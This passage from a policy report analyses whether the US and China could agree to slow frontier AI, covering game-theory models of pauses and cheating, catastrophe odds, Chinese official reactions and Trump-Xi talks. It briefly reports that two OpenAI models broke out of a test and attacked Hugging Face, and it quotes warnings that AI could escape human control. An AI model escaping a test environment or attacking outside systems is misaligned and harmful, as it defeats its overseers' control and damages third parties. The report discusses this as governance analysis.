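Chinese industrial policy could make an agreement harder to keep by giving China more computing power. With more chips, China would depend less on diffusion, which fades as the gap closes, so it would cover the last part of the gap faster. In the next table, from Gan, China is still six months behind, but its own research is stronger.

| Speed of China's own research, compared with American research | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which cooperation works |
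|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 months | Never begins |
| 100% (equal computing power) | 4.4 months | Never begins |

With equal computing power, deterring China would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The agreement couldn't start at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would reduce the required catch-up time to 3.45 months and allow the agreement to start.

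China may already be closer to the bottom of this table than the main example assumes. Parrack estimates that Chinese research runs at about 53% of the American speed. At that speed, an agreement with the original monitoring cost could barely begin.

A Chinese limit on computing power for research, by contrast, would lengthen the time China needs to catch up and so reduce the monitoring needed, even if it did not change the pace of frontier development in the United States. American export controls could do the same by restricting the growth of Chinese computing power, but they could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

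If China caught up in capability, any secret advance would immediately put one country ahead. An agreement could then work only if a small lead weren't enough for a decisive advantage. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage required a 12-month lead, but would never begin if it required only a six-month lead.

How long cooperation lasts also depends on what each country expects to win in a race. If the United States expected 55% of the control after a race and China expected 45%, China would gain less from the agreement and have more reason to cheat, and cooperation would end in month 10.8. Chinese policies that improve China's prospects in a race could therefore give it more reason to keep an agreement, even though more chips make cheating easier.

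### How much danger a joint pause removes

In Gan's illustrative figures for an 18-month takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the United States pauses alone for 12 months and 27% if both pause for 12 months. China's participation therefore lowers the risk by only two percentage points when the length of the pause stays the same.

A joint pause helps much more by lasting longer, since the two countries can pause together for two or three years.

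| Policy | Chance of catastrophe, 18-month takeoff | Chance of catastrophe, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| United States pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | 10% |

The length of the pause matters because most of the danger comes late. In the 18-month takeoff, three-quarters of it comes in the last three months, so a pause at the beginning helps mainly by giving researchers time to learn to make later systems safe. American safety research runs at about 2.2 times its normal speed during the pause, because it gets the computing power that would have gone to capability research. Under Gan's equations, a one-year pause lowers the danger from later American systems to about 11% of what it would have been, and a two-year pause lowers it to about 1%.

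All of these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes its takeoff. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause rises from 7% to 79%. The main reason is that China's safety research is slower. Two years of that research lower the danger from later Chinese systems only to about 36%, and China still has to complete its takeoff after the United States has finished.

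This assumption therefore affects the result more than whether China joins a 12-month pause does. The model includes no explanation of how the winner would end the danger from the other country's AI. That power would also be an awkward outcome for an agreement between rivals, since each would have signed partly to avoid being at the other's mercy.

Shared safety research would make the result depend less on this assumption. If China did as much safety research as the United States, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause would fall by 39%, even if the first arrival ended the danger. The benefit should be larger if the danger continued, because China would complete its takeoff with much better safety knowledge. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. It would also require much less intrusive inspection than a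 training ban would.

### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

In Gan's game, a country always gains by cheating when its rival has paused. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when a selfish government would choose to pause its work on superintelligence, even without inspectors.

Winning safely is worth 1 in the model, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both countries lose *C* in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, but its chance is lower if its rival races.

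Take two equally capable countries in a contest where the loser gets nothing, so *W* is 1, and assume they are fairly certain about what building superintelligence requires. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*).

This equals 0.5 when *C* is about 1.6. If a catastrophe would be worse than that, neither country wants to break a joint pause. But if its rival is already racing, a country that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, so it will pause only if *C* is above 8.9.

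| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | What two equally capable countries do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they don't |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

A clear lead changes this pattern. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both countries raced or both paused. By the paper's formulas, both race if *C* is below about 2.9, and both pause if it is above 3.1. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it. The lead therefore rules out a joint pause at some values of *C* where equal countries could have paused together with enough trust. But above 3.1 the two countries no longer need trust, because the leader would pause even if the follower raced, and the follower would then do better by pausing too.

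Pausing also becomes more attractive if losing is less bad. If the loser got 30% of the value of winning, the figures for equal countries would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is less favorable to a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues credit it with showing how competition leads developers to neglect safety, especially when they know too much about a rival's progress. In the model, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, on a continuous scale, and the harm they suffer from a catastrophe never exceeds the value of winning. In the example of two equal countries above, the same limit would keep *C* at or below 1, and both would always race. The newer paper's results are more hopeful largely because it allows catastrophe to be worse than defeat, which is reasonable if the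 catastrophe could be human extinction.

The same change would remove the need for monitoring in Gan's game. If a country that advanced alone faced a 34% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, it would gain no more from cheating than the 2.5 it gets from cooperating. Each country would still race if it expected the other to, so cooperation would still require trust.

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is growing. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, a 2023 American executive order and the safety institutes that several governments set up. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and Trump revoked the executive order in 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

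In the model, both countries have the same view of the danger, but real governments may disagree. Using the figures for equal countries, a government that put the harm from a catastrophe at 10 would pause whatever its rival did, while one that put it at 1 would race. The cautious government would then delay only its own programme, and a joint pause would require convincing the other government or deterring it through inspections.

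## Whether China would join or follow a slowdown

Chinese leaders often say that AI must stay under human control, but they don't appear to have offered to slow its development. In September 2026, officials and state media treated American calls for a slowdown mainly as attempts to hold China back. Two months later, the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could escape human control and threaten human survival.

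China could take part in a slowdown in three ways. It could sign an agreement with the United States and let inspectors check that it complied. It could match American rules without promising anything. Or it could slow its developers as a side effect of rules it adopted for its own reasons, such as protecting the Communist Party's hold on power. The third route seems most likely because it requires no trust between the two governments, though none of China's current rules does much to slow research.

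### The response to Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published a proposal to slow AI development as far as the American lead allows. Two days later, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy, although Trump had already rejected the idea of slowing down.

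The state newspaper Global Times asked three Chinese researchers about the essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called the proposal hostile and said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

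On 16 September the newspaper extended the criticism to American officials who opposed a slowdown. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought both camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is a small counterexample.

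Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was less specific. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm global AI governance and called for AI's "open and inclusive development", but didn't say whether China would slow down.

These reactions are good evidence that Beijing would refuse Amodei's terms. A commentary by the Chinese news site Guancha accurately reported that Amodei wanted any slowdown in the near future to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. The reactions are weaker evidence of how China would answer an offer that restricted both countries equally. One of the experts in Qi's article, the trade researcher Zhou Mi, called for more coordination among major economies.

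### Chinese scholars on a conditional pause

Anthropic had made a different proposal in its June report, *When AI Builds Itself*. The company warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. It called for leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together if each could verify that the others had done so.

In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that such a pause would work:

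- Inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train AI secretly in a private data centre. No independent body yet exists to check.
- Nuclear treaties cover weapons that change slowly. Developers update frontier models every few months or weeks, so AI could advance by several generations before negotiators finished.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also work on AI, and no agreement could cover them all.
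- Governments see rapid progress as a matter of national security, and "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities".

The argument about start-ups is the weakest, because few start-ups have enough chips to train a frontier model. Governments could also track large stocks of chips, which would partly answer the argument about secrecy. The argument about national security is harder to dismiss, and it applies to China as much as to the United States.

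The Fudan scholars also questioned Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially to go public three days before it proposed the pause, and it released two stronger models five days afterwards. American intelligence agencies were using its systems. A Chinese official who accepted this account would see little reason to trust a pause that Anthropic helped to design.

But the scholars mainly object to a pause that relies on companies, arguing that corporate initiatives are unlikely to work unless states enforce them. This objection leaves open an agreement between governments. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the same university's AI governance centre wrote that the long-term prospects for US-China cooperation on AI "remain promising" (Fudan University).

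### Why a follower might keep going

China would gain ground if the United States slowed down alone, but it would stay behind for longer if both slowed equally. A government that expects to catch up soon therefore has a reason to refuse a joint slowdown, even if it thinks AI is dangerous.

Some Chinese writers expect China to catch up. Zhou Li (2026) wrote in an essay of 23 September that the gap in frontier technology between China and the United States "continues to narrow". Zhou cited Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, and argued that cheap open-weight models were a powerful challenge to American companies that charge for access to closed models. On this view, joining a slowdown would interrupt a strategy that is working for China.

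China might have less incentive to resist a slowdown if it fell further behind, as some forecasters expect. Beijing might then prefer a joint slowdown that kept the gap from growing. It might also spend more on its own chips, as it has done so far.

### The warning in Qiushi

Chinese concern about loss of control became more visible in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. A commentary on the website of Qiushi, the party's theory journal, described the attack on 24 July and said that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. It quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated.

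In the commentary, Zhong Yan advised speeding up AI governance while continuing to develop the technology, and said that the right response was "by no means to refuse to develop and use" AI. Zhong wanted leading companies to research prudently and add guardrails. Zhong blamed the attack on America's lax approach, but also thought that Europe's strict rules were bad for innovation.

On 16 November, Qiushi itself published a stronger warning online, in an essay by Qing Yuan on the challenges of global AI governance. Qing writes that "frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints". During an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, Qing warns that AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qing describes these dangers in the journal's own voice, while Zhong had mostly reported what experts thought.

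Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post. Qiushi's website repeated the passage in an extract on 27 November, so its editors evidently did not consider it a slip.

Still, the essay doesn't call for a slowdown. The warning is one sentence in a list of risks that also includes faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. According to Qiushi's summary, the essay proposes safety "red lines", better monitoring and emergency plans, but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, and it opposes imposing one regulatory model on every country.

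Qing recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, where success would build trust for harder subjects later. This approach could take years, which is a problem if dangerous systems are as close as the essay implies.

Qing also criticises countries that bypass the United Nations to form "club-style small circles". The second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies in democracies agree on standards before anyone approaches China, fits that description. Beijing would probably prefer talks at the United Nations or at the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in 2026.

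### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

At the second, in Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. By 17 November, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

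The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention that agreement, but reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

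None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. The military one concerns how armed forces use AI, and an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Trump has also resisted anything stronger. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules for AI on the same day Xi asked for coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

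Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, recommended five results in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The governments have clearly achieved only one of them.

| Proposed result | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in September, with details unclear |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing | None announced |
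| A working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to pace the frontier | A regular dialogue that covers testing, with no announced work on pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | None announced |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | None announced |

Analysts disagree about how much the talks could achieve. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, adds in its headline, "Don't count them out either."

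Trump and Xi's next chance to take up AI is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but they may choose easier subjects. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, as saying that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls and could build trust. Qing's advice to begin with less sensitive subjects follows the same reasoning.

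### How chip restrictions affect Beijing's choice

The chip restrictions that Amodei wants alongside a slowdown also affect what China would gain by joining.

Suppose that, in the invented example from the start of this report, new chip restrictions would delay China by six months and a joint slowdown would delay each country by 12 months.

| Policy | United States arrives | China arrives | China's lag |
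|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, no new restrictions | month 24 | month 31 | 7 months |
| No slowdown, new restrictions | month 24 | month 37 | 13 months |
| Joint slowdown, new restrictions stay | month 36 | month 49 | 13 months |
| Joint slowdown, United States lifts the new restrictions | month 36 | month 43 | 7 months |

If the restrictions stay whatever China does, China would be 13 months behind whether or not it joined the slowdown, and its only gain from joining would be a lower risk of disaster. If the United States lifted the restrictions in return, joining would also bring China six months closer to the leader. Restrictions can therefore encourage China to cooperate if cooperating would end them. Amodei's September proposal did not offer to lift them in exchange for cooperation.

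Access to more computing power is the concession most likely to attract Beijing to an agreement to slow AI development, but the United States would have a good reason to refuse it. More computing power would let China catch up faster, which would make the agreement harder to keep.

It's uncertain how much Beijing would value American chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. But Moonshot expects the time between its major model releases to double if it loses its overseas computing, so at least one leading developer would benefit a great deal from looser rules.

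Qing argues in the Qiushi essay that repeated rounds of unilateral export controls have reduced trust between the major powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. This argument suits the Chinese government, which wants the controls removed. But the controls haven't ended the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and overseas data centres on 16 November, and three days later Xi asked Trump for closer coordination.

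### A signed and verified agreement

The best evidence that China might negotiate limits on dangerous AI is a post from its state broadcaster, CCTV, around the start of September. The Center for American Progress says the post was widely seen as a statement of China's conditions for the coming talks. CCTV asked the United States to separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and to prove that any rules would apply equally to American companies. It also raised the possibility of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm.

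The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has made a lot of progress towards meeting the condition about its own companies. For example, Washington used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. But the federal system for reviewing new models is secret, so Beijing can't check how it works. The White House also chose a voluntary accord over binding rules at the end of September.

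An agreement on dangerous capabilities could slow development if it stopped companies from training certain models, but it might only require tests before release. China hasn't said which kind it has in mind, or whether it would let American inspectors into its data centres, which a verified slowdown would probably require.

On 8 September, Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei opposed an American pause without China, but on 6 December he wrote that the chance of China joining a global pause was "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

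Britain is seeking a broader agreement that would be easier to sign. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Xi has used very similar language about human control, so China could probably support much of the compact. The United States might be harder to persuade because Trump opposes global rules. Even if both signed, Burnham's principles would not directly limit the pace of development. Independent checks could delay some releases, depending on who carried them out and whether they could block a release.

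### Matching American rules without an agreement

The United States and China could avoid the hardest negotiations if each slowed down in response to the other without a formal agreement. The United States could slow its own developers first, then let them speed up again if China didn't do the same. The AI Futures Project hopes China might follow an American example in this way. Helen Toner, quoted by the Center for American Progress, similarly thinks the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed in its own AI systems and how it is responding.

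There is little evidence that China would follow a slowdown, and the United States has not yet adopted a binding one for it to match. No Chinese developer appears to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay, but the delay was short and Anthropic's American rivals didn't match it either. CCTV's demand that American rules also apply to American companies suggests that the United States would have to slow its own companies first, but it doesn't show that China would then follow.

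Observers would also struggle to tell whether China was deliberately matching an American slowdown. Chinese developers would have less American work to copy, so they would probably slow down whether or not Beijing wanted them to. Chip restrictions have the same effect. For example, reports attribute Z.AI's missed release in November to American restrictions. A Chinese company that had enough chips to train a larger model and chose not to would be better evidence of matching.

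### Domestic rules that slow development

China already regulates AI to control information, protect the public and guide its industry, and it didn't wait for the United States to do so first. It is unclear whether fear of losing control would lead it to restrict training or research as well.

On 6 December, Amodei described a scenario he considers more realistic than a joint pause, in which democracies restrict China's access to technology while China limits its own AI development because AI threatens the Communist Party. This would not require Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement or trust each other.

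The Center for American Progress gives a similar reason for China to act. The Chinese Communist Party's main interest is staying in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. But the think tank also suspects that the party believes it has Chinese labs under control and sees a rushed American release as the greater danger. If so, Beijing would have a much stronger motive to ask the United States for restraint than to restrain Chinese developers.

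Beijing's actions so far fit that view. Its binding rules leave most research unrestricted, and both Qiushi pieces recommend continued development. Some experts took Xi's July remarks on risk as a sign that China might restrict open-weight models if they caused security problems, but such restrictions would mainly affect the spread of AI. The planned AI law could go further if its safety standards covered training.

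A serious accident involving a Chinese model might change how the Communist Party views China's AI laboratories. Beijing could then act quickly, as it did when it cracked down on technology companies in 2020. It could also blame one careless company and leave the others alone.
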